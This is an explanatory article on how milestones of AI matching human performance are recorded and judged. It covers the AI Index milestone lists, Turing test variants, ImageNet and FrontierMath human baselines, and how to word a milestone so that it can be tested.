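# Keeping count of human-parity milestones in AI: how achievements are defined, judged and scored

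## What a milestone ledger is and what it is used for

A milestone ledger is a maintained list of tasks on which artificial intelligence might match people, with a verdict on each task and usually a date and some evidence. Some ledgers also include a total. People keep these lists because there is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Smaller claims can be tested, for example by the result of a chess match or the mark on an examination, so anyone can record task by task where machines have caught up.

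An entry can be very short. The one below is based on a result that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats as the current standard for a sound comparison.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Solve the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Human standard | A gold-medal score, in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit |
| Date | 2025 |
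| Evidence | 35 of 42 points for Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, with official certification |
| Verdict | Achieved |

A milestone consists of a task and a human standard, and a system either has or has not met it. Human parity means performing as well as a named group of people on a named task under named conditions. Here the people are the Olympiad's contestants, and their measured performance is the human baseline. An entry should record the conditions as well as the score. In 2024 two other DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard, but experts first had to put the problems into formal notation and the systems then ran for days. Without these details, an entry would suggest that the systems were tested under the same conditions as the contestants. A careful entry also describes the harness, the software around a model that gives it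 tools, memory and attempts. Where scores are close, the ledger's keeper needs to have chosen a margin before the test, which is the largest shortfall from the baseline that still counts as parity. The resolution is the decision, by a named judge or rule, on whether the system has met the milestone.

An achieved milestone is one that the ledger's own rules count as met. A frontier milestone is one that no system has yet met (a "frontier model", by contrast, is one of the most capable models of its day). A contested milestone falls between the two, because informed people who know the same result disagree about whether it meets the standard. Contested milestones complicate totals, since each counts as 0 in a strict count and 1 in a lenient one. Partial credit is any score in between, and half credit counts every contested milestone as 0.5.

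### Scores and verdicts

Ledgers resemble benchmark leaderboards, which rank systems by their scores on a fixed test. But whoever keeps a ledger must also judge whether a score amounts to human parity, which can't be determined from the score alone.

The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, the third edition of a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University, leaves GLUE off its list of human-level milestones. GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks that appeared in May 2018, and by June 2019 the best systems had passed the score of non-expert people. The report gives no reason for the omission, but it quotes Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group developed the test, as saying that "we haven't solved language understanding yet in any satisfying way". It adds that successful models could be exploiting statistical patterns in the data. On GLUE's successor,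 SuperGLUE, Google's T5 model reached 88.9 within five months, against a human baseline just under 90. A ledger would record that as parity if it allowed a margin of two points, but not if it required the model to match the baseline.

Whether an AI system has matched humans can depend on a test condition that a single score doesn't show. RE-Bench tests AI agents on complex tasks with a time limit. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the top systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but that the humans outscored the systems two to one when given 32 hours. A leaderboard can list both results, but a ledger entry that doesn't specify a time limit could be marked as either met or unmet.

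### The AI Index lists, 2017 to 2019

The AI Index kept something close to a ledger for three editions. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) cautiously headed its section "Towards Human Performance" and listed a few areas where systems had made significant progress towards matching or exceeding people. In *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) changed the heading to "Human-Level Performance Milestones" and described the earlier list as a timeline of cases where AI "reached or beat" the human level. They added four achievements, which brought the list to fifteen. The 2019 edition kept all fifteen and extended the list to eighteen.

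| Year printed | Task | Comparison with people | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Othello | Beat the top-ranked US player in 1989 and the world champion in 1997 | 2017 |
| 1995 | Checkers | Beat the world champion | 2017 |
| 1997 | Chess | Beat the world champion | 2017 |
| 2011 | *Jeopardy!* quiz | Beat two former winners | 2017 |
| 2015 | Atari games | Human level in a majority of 49 games | 2017 |
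| 2016 | Labelling ImageNet photographs | Error under 3%, against about 5% for people | 2017 |
| 2016 | Go | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 2017 |
| 2017 | Skin cancer classification | Comparable with 21 dermatologists | 2017 |
| 2017 | Speech recognition (Switchboard) | "Within close range" of parity | 2017 |
| 2017 | Poker | Two programs beat professional or top players | 2017 |
| 2017 | *Ms. Pac-Man* | Reached the maximum score; no people named | 2017 |
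| 2018 | *Capture the Flag* (video game) | Higher win rate than strong players | 2018 |
| 2018 | *Dota 2* (video game) | Beat amateur teams, with restrictions | 2018 |
| 2018 | Prostate cancer grading | 70% accuracy, against 61% for general pathologists | 2018 |
| 2018 | Chinese–English translation | Human-level quality on a news test set | 2018 |
| 2018 | Protein structure (AlphaFold) | More accurate than before; no people named | 2019 |
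| 2019 | *StarCraft II* | Beat a top professional | 2019 |
| 2019 | Detecting diabetic retinopathy | More accurate than specialists, with slightly more false alarms | 2019 |

Eleven of the eighteen entries are games. The list has no verdict column because inclusion served as the verdict, and it has no contested or frontier entries. As a result, the standard for inclusion is oddly loose in places. "Human level" means a world champion in checkers but an amateur team in *Dota 2*, where, by the entry's own account, the system had failed to beat professionals. The Switchboard result is described only as near parity. AlphaFold is compared with earlier accuracy, and it is hard to see what human level it reached.

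The dates are also imprecise. The Othello entry is dated 1980 but describes matches played in 1989 and 1997. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition, is dated 2016 in the list, but an earlier page of the same 2019 report says that a method first surpassed human performance in 2015. The 2018 edition called the ImageNet task "object detection" and the 2019 edition called it "object classification", with the same figures. The AI Index (2021) explains in its footnotes that the human baseline, which its editors call "a very rough baseline", came from a single Stanford graduate student who practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong.

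Shoham and the Stanford group warned readers not to over-interpret the list, because the tasks were highly specific and success at one did not show whether a system could generalise to others. The 2019 edition repeats the warning almost word for word. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who worked on the first report, had made the same point to the press. *Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) reports his praise for advances in image and voice recognition, then explains that systems trained for such tasks can do little else and cannot adapt if the task changes slightly. The editors did not add up the milestones, although the 2018 edition did combine research papers, course enrolments and venture investment into an equally weighted "AI Vibrancy Index".

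The 2019 edition's introduction to the list announces two new achievements, but the list adds three, perhaps because AlphaFold is dated 2018. On the next page, the editors ask two questions that a list of successes cannot answer: how to weight sub-tasks when assessing overall progress, and how to measure tasks on which there is no progress.

None of the seven chapters in the next edition, published in 2021, is devoted to the list, and the highlights of its technical chapter do not mention it. Because the list was only part of a chapter in 2019, this is good evidence, but not proof, that the editors dropped it. Later editions compare AI with humans benchmark by benchmark. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) states that AI beats humans "on some tasks, but not on all", with AI ahead in image classification and English understanding but behind in competition-level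 mathematics. Mathematics soon moved to the first group, as the Olympiad entry shows. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a similar chart covering 1998 to 2024. Its caption cautions, as the milestone lists did not, that some of the earlier results came from specialised systems rather than general-purpose ones. Two lines that cross the human level on such a chart may therefore represent quite different achievements.

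### A scholarly counterpart in 2026

In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues at the University of Central Florida reviewed the expert baselines that AI systems crossed between 2023 and 2026. They describe no search protocol and give no total, so their paper cannot establish how many crossings there have been. The paper is useful mainly because they sort the crossings by how far each can be trusted. They trust a crossing most if an outside body graded it, if the problems were new to the system, or if someone audited the test.

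The two milestones that stand out by that standard are the Olympiad gold medal and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In late 2023, PhD-level specialists scored 65% on GPQA, or 74% after discounting errors they identified themselves, while the best model scored 39%. Within roughly a year, the leading reasoning models had passed the experts. An audit by the research organisation Epoch AI found that the large majority of questions in GPQA's Diamond subset were valid.

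Medical diagnosis is a harder case. Nori and colleagues reported in 2025 that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences, on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the cases were selected for being extreme, the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues, and the study is the vendor's own preprint. Margondai and colleagues discount the result in their text but still place it on the "crossed" side of their summary chart, labeled as a vendor preprint. A ledger with just these three entries that treated the diagnosis result as contested would have a strict count of two, a lenient count of three, and a half-credit total of 2.5.

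The review also covers OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals graded the results without knowing whether a human expert or a model had produced them. They rated the best 2025 model's output as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the tasks, so the experts still won most comparisons. The review accepts the finding that models improved rapidly, but not the finding about the level they reached.

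On the other side the review lists four families of abilities where people keep an advantage:

- **Long, reliable work.** In a simulated software company with 175 tasks, the best agents completed about 30% without help.
- **Unfamiliar problems.** In ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, while leading systems scored under 5% at its release in 2025.
- **Knowing when one is wrong.** Language models state high confidence whether or not they are right.
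- **Learning from little data, and physical action.** Models train on at least a thousand times as many words as a child meets by the age of thirteen, and robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks.

These are areas of weakness, and each would need a task and a standard before a ledger could list it as a frontier milestone. They also go out of date. The ARC-AGI-2 score dates from the benchmark's launch and no longer describes the best systems. Margondai and colleagues concede that several human advantages shrank or disappeared while they were writing, and they ask readers to treat the paper as a snapshot that will become outdated.

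### Why people write the verdicts down

One reason to keep a written record is the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once machines can do it. Chess is the usual example. Many people had considered it a sign of real thought, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said the machine had merely calculated by brute force. In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck called this pattern an "odd paradox", in which successful work passes into other fields and AI researchers keep only the problems they have not solved.

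When people stop using a task as a test of understanding because a machine has mastered it, they can be moving the goalposts, and a dated ledger entry helps expose that. Anyone who agreed in advance that beating the champion was the standard cannot later deny that Deep Blue met it. Some philosophers, however, defend the reclassification. They argue that if a machine can play superb chess by search alone, people have learned something about chess and have a reason to stop using it as a test of understanding. A ledger is compatible with both views as long as its verdicts concern the task, because "A computer beat the world champion in 1997" remains true whatever anyone now thinks chess requires.

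The oldest use of milestone ledgers is to inform the public. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) names policy makers, business executives and the general public among the AI Index's intended readers, and the World Economic Forum (2024) put the Index's chart of AI against human performance first among its ten takeaways from that year's report. Individuals now keep public trackers too, including Alan Thompson's checklist for superintelligence, his countdown to AGI and a tracker for the *AI 2027* scenario. The verdict on a milestone also determines who pays in a bet, and it can determine when one side of a contract gains or loses a right.

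The remaining use of a ledger is in forecasting, because scoring a prediction requires a verdict on whether the milestone was reached. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reviewed his own published forecasts and marked them true, false or too soon to resolve. He marked one "barely false" because he had predicted that a program using deep learning would finish third or better in a *StarCraft* tournament, and it finished fourth. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at particular tasks. The answers included 2024 for translating languages, 2027 for driving a truck and 2053 for surgery. A follow-up survey in 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), included 32 of the same tasks. Compared with 2022, the expected dates were earlier for 21 of them and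 later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier.

The survey team kept every task from the original list, whether or not they thought machines had already done it. They therefore didn't have to judge which tasks had been achieved, but a forecast can now give a future date for something another list records as already done. Translation is the clearest example. The AI Index had listed Chinese–English translation as a human-level achievement of 2018, based on one test set of news stories. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 put human-level translation at around 2025. The two need not contradict each other, because the AI Index entry covers a single language pair and a single test set, while the forecast is not limited to either.

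## Writing a milestone that can be shown to be unmet

Fuller wording would have distinguished the translation entry from the translation forecast. It would also have let readers work out, before any test, which results would leave each milestone unmet. If no possible result would leave a milestone unmet, the verdict on it carries no information.

A testable milestone has eight parts: a task, the people to compare the AI with, the conditions, a measure, a margin, a number of attempts, a deadline and a judge. If one is missing, somebody can usually dispute the verdict.

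### From a vague claim to a testable one

The claim that AI writes as well as a novelist is too vague for any result to refute. If a doubter points to a dull chapter, a believer can still point to a fine paragraph as evidence for the claim.

"Writes" could mean producing anything from a sentence to a trilogy, so the first step is to define the task as producing a complete English novel of at least 80,000 words from a one-paragraph brief. Steve Newman, a software engineer, proposed a similar milestone in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*. He liked the novel as a test because the writer has to manage plot, character and theme over a long project without losing continuity. The revised claim still has no human standard, so a very bad novel would satisfy it.

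Naming the people an AI must match sets the standard for a milestone. They might be novelists with at least two published books, writing from the same briefs as the AI. Matching first-time authors or prize-winners would be a different milestone.

Next, the claim needs conditions. Newman rules out significant human input, including editing. Most human authors get help, so he suggests treating the test as one for an AI author and an AI editor together. The rewritten claim can follow him by barring anyone from editing the machine's text or choosing between its drafts, while the novelists work with their editors as usual. It should also limit spending, and the novelists' fee is a natural limit.

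A milestone that requires an AI to write novels "as well as" people needs a measure of quality. Newman thinks sales are a poor one because an AI novel could sell for many accidental reasons. Readers could instead choose the better of two novels written from the same brief, one by a person and one by an AI, without knowing who or what wrote either. The measure would then be how often they choose the AI's novel.

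If the two sets of novels were equally good, the machine would win about half the time. Suppose the ledger's keeper accepts a shortfall of ten percentage points, which makes the pass mark 40%. The keeper has to publish that margin before anyone reads the novels, because someone who has already seen a result of 38% may find reasons to widen it to twelve points.

The number of attempts matters because a developer who generates 500 novels and submits the best has tested selection as much as writing. So the system writes one novel for each of forty briefs, and all forty count. With a deadline and a judge added, the claim reads:

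> By 31 December 2029, the AI system that the organiser chose at the start of that year will have written one novel of at least 80,000 words for each of forty unpublished briefs, without human editing or selection, and for no more than a novelist's fee per book. Forty novelists, each with at least two published books, will each have written a novel from a different one of these briefs. Five readers per pair, who do not know which novel is the machine's, will have preferred it in at least 80 of 200 choices. A panel named in advance will settle disputes. If the test does not take place, the entry is void.

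A score of 71 out of 200 would leave this milestone unmet. The test would be slow and very expensive, which helps explain why people so often settle for an examination or a game.

### What one success or one failure can prove

"Some AI system can do X" is an existential claim, meaning that at least one system does X when run in at least one way. One well-documented success proves it, but even a thousand failures don't refute it, because another system might succeed, or the same system might succeed with better instructions.

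Alan Turing, the British mathematician, chose this kind of claim deliberately. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he considered why nobody should simply try his test on the computers of the day. He answered that he was asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", so no failure by an actual computer could count against the claim.

To be shown unmet, a milestone needs a deadline, which limits which systems count, and a fixed test, which limits how they may be run. For example, "Some system will pass test T by date D" is false if D arrives and every system that took the test has failed. Supporters could always wait for the next system if there were no deadline. If there were no fixed test, they could say that a system could have done the task, or that one did and nobody recorded it.

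"AI is reliably as good as people at X" is a claim about a rate. Let *p* be the share of tasks of kind X that a particular system completes, *h* the share that the chosen people complete, and *m* the margin. The claim is then

*p* ≥ *h* − *m*.

Nobody can try every task, but a random sample can be strong evidence against the claim. Suppose people complete 95% of the tasks and the margin is five points, so the system must complete at least 90%. If it completes only 38 of 50 sampled tasks, the claim is very hard to maintain, because a system whose true rate was 90% would do that badly only about three times in a thousand. A single success is almost no evidence about *p*.

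The everyday phrase "AI can do X" can mean that AI has done X at least once or that it does X reliably. In an argument, people may defend the first claim, which needs only one good example, while their audience hears the second. A ledger can avoid this confusion by giving the two claims separate entries.

Existential milestones have another weakness, which is that a system can meet them by a fluke. Newman's example is the first published work of fiction by an AI. That happened in 1984, he writes, with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, the work of a program called Racter. It is a 120-page collection of stories, aphorisms, poems and imagined conversations, and in one passage a jackal watches a crow while the narrator wonders whether the jackal will eat it. Newman considers the book little more than a stunt, which would probably never have found a publisher if a person had written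 it. Racter was a simple special-purpose program with none of the abilities that authorship normally takes. (A careful ledger would also ask how much of the book the program wrote unaided.)

Newman calls this a degenerate solution, meaning that the system satisfies the words of the milestone without having the ability that made the milestone interesting. His four requirements for a good milestone are that it rules out such solutions, is clear and easy to evaluate, indicates real impact on the economy and society, and addresses the question of interest directly. Racter's book met the milestone because publication was the only standard, and publishers may want a book for its novelty. The forty-novel test avoids this problem by hiding the authorship from the readers. Newman similarly excludes scientific results that are publishable only because an AI produced them.

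### One name for several Turing tests

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the phrase "Turing test" most properly refers to Turing's own proposal, though people also use it more loosely. Turing began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often. The proposal sets a human baseline, the rate at which men fool interrogators, but doesn't specify how many games to play or what kind of interrogator to use.

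Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. That amounts to fooling the interrogator at least 30% of the time, although Turing did not call the figure a pass mark.

The rules of a 2002 bet are much more detailed. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, later ran a version of the test with large language models. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) presented the first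 results as a preprint, and a journal version with an extra experiment followed in May 2026.

| | Turing's paper | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | One interrogator, one machine, one person | Three judges, one computer, three people | One interrogator, one machine, one person |
| Time | Five minutes, in the forecast | Two hours per interview | Five minutes, later fifteen |
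| Standard | Interrogators err as often as they do with a man in the machine's place | At least two judges call the computer human, and its median rank for humanness equals or beats that of at least two of the people | Interrogators do no better than chance at picking the person |
| Deadline | About 2000, in the forecast | End of 2029 | None |
| Judge of the result | Not named | A committee of three, under written rules | The researchers, who registered their hypotheses beforehand |

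In the five-minute experiments, each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side, then chose which was human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they produced 1,023 games for analysis. Some models received a bare prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave some background. Others also received a persona: a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give these win rates, meaning the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person:

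| System | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, bare prompt | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 17% | 25% |

Whether a system passed depends on the pass mark applied to this table. If the mark is the 30% in Turing's forecast, GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt passes among Prolific participants and fails among students. Jones and Bergen instead count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, and by that rule both models pass in both groups with the persona. A stricter rule would require a win rate significantly above 50%, and Llama with the persona would then pass only among Prolific participants. GPT-4.5 with the persona passes under all three rules, so its result is the most secure.

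The table also shows why a failure proves little about what a system can do. Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the bare prompt and 73% with the persona. A tester who had tried only the bare prompt on students would have recorded a clear failure.

Five minutes is short, so the researchers ran a fifteen-minute version with 205 new participants. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. This is good evidence that the earlier result did not depend on time pressure, but fifteen minutes is still far shorter than the two-hour interviews in the bet. The interrogators were laypeople with no reward for accuracy, and the researchers suggest trying experts and incentives.

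Some easier tests are also called the Turing test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each participant talked to a single partner, either a person or a machine, so they had no human alongside the machine for comparison. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, though they judged real people to be human more often. A ledger that records only "passed the Turing test" would give all these results the same entry.

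Kurzweil had reason to accept a loose version of the test, since a pass would win him the bet. But when people claimed in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, he found the chatbot lacking, and he expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet's written rules helped, because Goostman had not taken the test they describe. The rules also provide for a final session in 2029, so the bet cannot end in an argument about a test that nobody ran.

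A session consists of at least three trials, but even these rules don't say how many the computer must pass. Suppose the computer has a 30% chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others. It would fool at least two of the three judges in about 22% of trials, but it would have about a 52% chance of doing so at least once in three trials, so requiring only one pass would be too lenient. Requiring a pass in every trial would be too strict. Leaving ties aside, a computer that judges could not tell from the three people would rank in the top two only half the time, so it would usually fail at least one trial. The committee that writes the detailed procedure will have to set the number of passes required, preferably before the session.

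### Ten careful forecasts that still needed interpretation

The ten milestones that AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra set for the end of 2026 were more careful than most. She published them that January on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. There were two for each of five areas, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of meeting and a harder one at about 20%. In unclear cases, she allowed the system to spend about as much on computing as a person would charge for the task.

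"Hurtling through 2026" (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scored the ten milestones as they stood on 13 August. It treated two as met and five as not yet met. The other three depended on how one interpreted the task or the evidence.

The clearest success was solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems scored a perfect 42. An outside body set the problems and there was a mark scheme, so the result needed no interpretation. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was the clearest failure. Cotra reasoned that people had every commercial incentive to do this and that she would have heard if anyone had.

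Cotra could not say the same of a birthday party for about twenty children. Every component seemed achievable, but she knew of no example. Of the two AI models that helped her score the forecasts, Fable's assessment was that someone had probably done it without publicising it, and Sol's was that the milestone was still unmet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's assessment and marked the milestone unclear. A milestone that a single example would meet can stay unresolved if it has a deadline but no scheduled test. A test of ten parties with a set budget and a list of allergies would have produced an answer.

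The hardest milestone to judge was a paper, written from scratch, that could appear in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Several people objected that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". Racter's book was the reverse case, because it met the wording of a milestone but missed the point. Anyone who counts the mathematics milestone as met and Racter's as unmet needs a rule for doing so, or they will seem to be picking the verdicts they prefer. Splitting the mathematics milestone into "prove a publishable result" and "write the paper" would have avoided the problem.

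The milestones Cotra treated as met or unmet were also loosely worded in places. One was to play *Pokémon*, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play and about 112,000 steps, and in June Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. "As well as" could refer to finishing the game, the hours taken or the number of steps. Cotra prefers to compare the computation that a child's brain and a model use, which is reasonable, but the January wording doesn't mention it.

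The text of one task also changed. In the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January, AI had to match a top player's win rate in the card game *Slay the Spire 2* after some time to learn. In the August version, the top player has been playing for 50 hours. The change makes the standard easier to check and probably easier to meet. It didn't affect the verdict, because the agents she found had won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. If the agents had been close, the verdict could have depended on which version she used. A keeper who clarifies a milestone should date the change and keep the old text beside it.

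### Where the wording is hardest

The difficult part of the wording varies by domain. The table takes several of its tests from Newman's proposals.

| Domain | What would count as failure | Hardest part to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The system loses a match of agreed length to a named champion. | The task: the rules settle who won, but a win at chess does not establish general reasoning. |
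| Examinations | The system scores below the chosen candidates on a new paper. | The conditions: a model may have trained on very similar questions, and nobody outside the developer can easily check. |
| Conversation | Interrogators pick out the machine more often than chance allows. | The people: Llama with a persona won 45% of games against students and 65% among Prolific participants. |
| Creative work | Blind readers prefer the human work by more than the margin. | The measure: readers have no agreed scale for a good novel, and sales may reflect curiosity. |
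| Scientific discovery | By the deadline, no general-purpose system has produced a result that a competitive journal accepts on its merits. | The task: people may choose the problem, check the proof or write the paper, and each kind of help changes what the system did. |
| Household and manual tasks | The robot finishes the laundry in fewer unfamiliar homes than a house-sitter would. | The conditions: homes differ greatly, and the owner's advice can range from a brief word to step-by-step help. |
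| Paid professional work | Clients reject more of the system's work than of the professionals' work. | The task: once AI can do a type of job, that job leaves the market, and the remaining sample gets harder. |

Newman calls the problem in the last row self-pollution. He first encountered it in open-source software, where volunteers fix items from a public list of requests. If AI fixes everything it can, the requests still open will be those it can't fix, and its success rate on them will stay near zero however good it becomes. His colleague David Glazer suggested measuring the share of completed requests that AI handled without help. That would show the combined effect of the tools in use, with a delay, but it couldn't be used to test a new system. Freezing a sample of old jobs keeps the difficulty constant, but the solutions may then end up in training data.

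### Whether tight wording rewards narrow tricks

This precision has a drawback, because the tasks that are easiest to specify may also be the easiest for machines. Cotra says that she chose the tasks on her list partly because they were easy to specify, and that this made them disproportionately easier for AI. Newman makes the same argument about proxies, tests that stand in for the ability people care about. He writes that GPT-4 passed the bar examination while lacking the memory, reliable reasoning and grip on facts that a practising lawyer needs. Unlike a client, an examination booklet supplies everything a candidate needs to know about the case.

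The Turing test results are open to a similar complaint, since the models passed consistently only when told to act like a slangy teenager. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't explain success, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because if interrogators judge mainly by style, a machine with the right style could beat most people. Jones and Bergen concede that the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if given the same instructions.

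A milestone can be both precise and broad. Newman's laundry test, for example, requires the robot to work in several real homes that neither it nor its developers have seen, so preparing for one particular washing machine won't help. His milestone for scientific discovery excludes special-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, so a success has to come from a system with wider abilities. For language, *Understanding Is a Process* similarly calls for a series of tests that probe successes and failures in different dimensions of understanding.

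However, the rules have to require a broad range of questions. Turing thought that questions and answers could bring in almost any field of human endeavour, and an interrogator is free to ask about chess or arithmetic. But in the San Diego experiments, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A milestone meant to cover reasoning should therefore require interrogators to test it.

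Averaging can also hide a weak area in a broad test. A system that scores 95% in nine areas and 10% in the tenth has an average of 86.5%, which would clear a pass mark of 85%. A minimum score in each area would expose the gap, but someone would have to choose the areas and set the minimums, and each choice could be disputed. Newman thought only two of his own proposals met all his criteria, the laundry test and top marks in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. But the Putnam uses the same kind of self-contained questions that he distrusts in the bar exam.

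## Choosing the people a system is compared with

"Human level" can mean the level of an average adult, a trained worker, an expert, the best person alive, a team, or a person with tools such as a search engine. These levels can be far apart. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that collects human test results, lists two scores for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A computer science PhD student scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. A system that scored 60% would be above the student's level but well below the medallist's.

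*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems by default with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The adults would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. This group suits broad claims about general ability, but a milestone about surgery needs a comparison with surgeons, because most of the sample couldn't operate at all and a useless system might still beat their average.

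### ImageNet: one test and several dates

The labelling of ImageNet photographs shows how much the choice of people can matter. In the usual version of the test, a person sees a photograph, picks five of 1,000 categories, and is right if any of the five matches the official label. The AI Index took its human baseline from the Stanford graduate student who got 5.1% wrong, but other people have taken the test too.

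For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the ImageNet task. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. They were not a random sample and had no time limit, so the scores partly reflect how patient each person was. The results for trained people come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The Stanford student was the first of two annotators. The second practised on only 100 images and then made 31 errors on 258 images. The researchers also calculated the error rate of an "optimistic" human, who counts as right whenever either annotator was right.

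| People | Error rate | When a system did better |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 (AlexNet, 15.3%) |
| Second annotator, after 100 practice images | 12% | By 2014 (GoogLeNet, 5.8% on the same images) |
| Best of the five untrained people | 11% | By 2014 (GoogLeNet, 6.7%) |
| First annotator, after 500 practice images | 5.1% | 2015 (ResNet, 4.5%) |
| Either annotator right, on 204 images | 2.4% | After 2015 (ResNet fell short) |

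AI Impacts uses 2012 for the untrained level and 2015 for the trained one. Neither date is wrong, but a ledger that lists only "human level, 2015" omits that the comparison is with the trained student. The 2015 date is also less certain. The student's error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, which includes ResNet's 4.5%. ResNet had therefore matched the student but not clearly done better.

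That interval accounts for chance in the choice of images but not for differences between people, and the second annotator's error rate was more than twice the first's. More practice may explain the gap, or the first annotator may have been better at the task; two people are too few to tell. No one can add a row for the best person alive either, because, as AI Impacts points out, ImageNet labelling is not a popular activity, so nobody knows what a talented person could do after years of training.

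The labels cause a further problem. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a study in which roughly 20% of the images examined had more than one valid label. A person can therefore give a correct answer and be marked wrong, while a system trained on thousands of similar labels can learn which valid answer is likely to be the official one. Allowing five guesses reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

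### FrontierMath: an average team or all the teams together

For very hard tasks, evaluators often choose between comparing a system with one group of people and comparing it with several. In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 mathematics problems that range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields Medalists. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts took part, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Epoch AI compared the teams with o4-mini-medium, then the leading AI system on the benchmark.

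| | On the 23 problems | Adjusted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | About 30% |
| Solved by at least one team | About 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | About 37% |

The model solved five problems, and the average team solved between four and five. This result would have counted as parity in a ledger whose stated standard was "an average team of strong mathematicians", but not in one whose standard was the pooled score.

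Epoch gives both figures because each is biased. The advanced problems came from four fields, and no team had an expert in all of them, so the average probably understates what a fully qualified team could do. The pooled score is too generous to people, because it gives them up to eight attempts at a problem and the model only one. If each of eight teams independently has a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 57%. A fairer comparison with the pooled score would give the model eight attempts as well. The optimistic human in the ImageNet study has the same advantage on a smaller scale.

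The right-hand column adjusts for the competition being harder than the full benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition and 40% of the full set, so Epoch weighted the scores for each level of difficulty to match the full set. Epoch had reason to distrust the result, because the same adjustment predicts 37% for o4-mini-medium, which had actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch suggests that the easier competition problems may have been unusually easy for their level, and it puts the human baseline somewhere between 30% and 50%.

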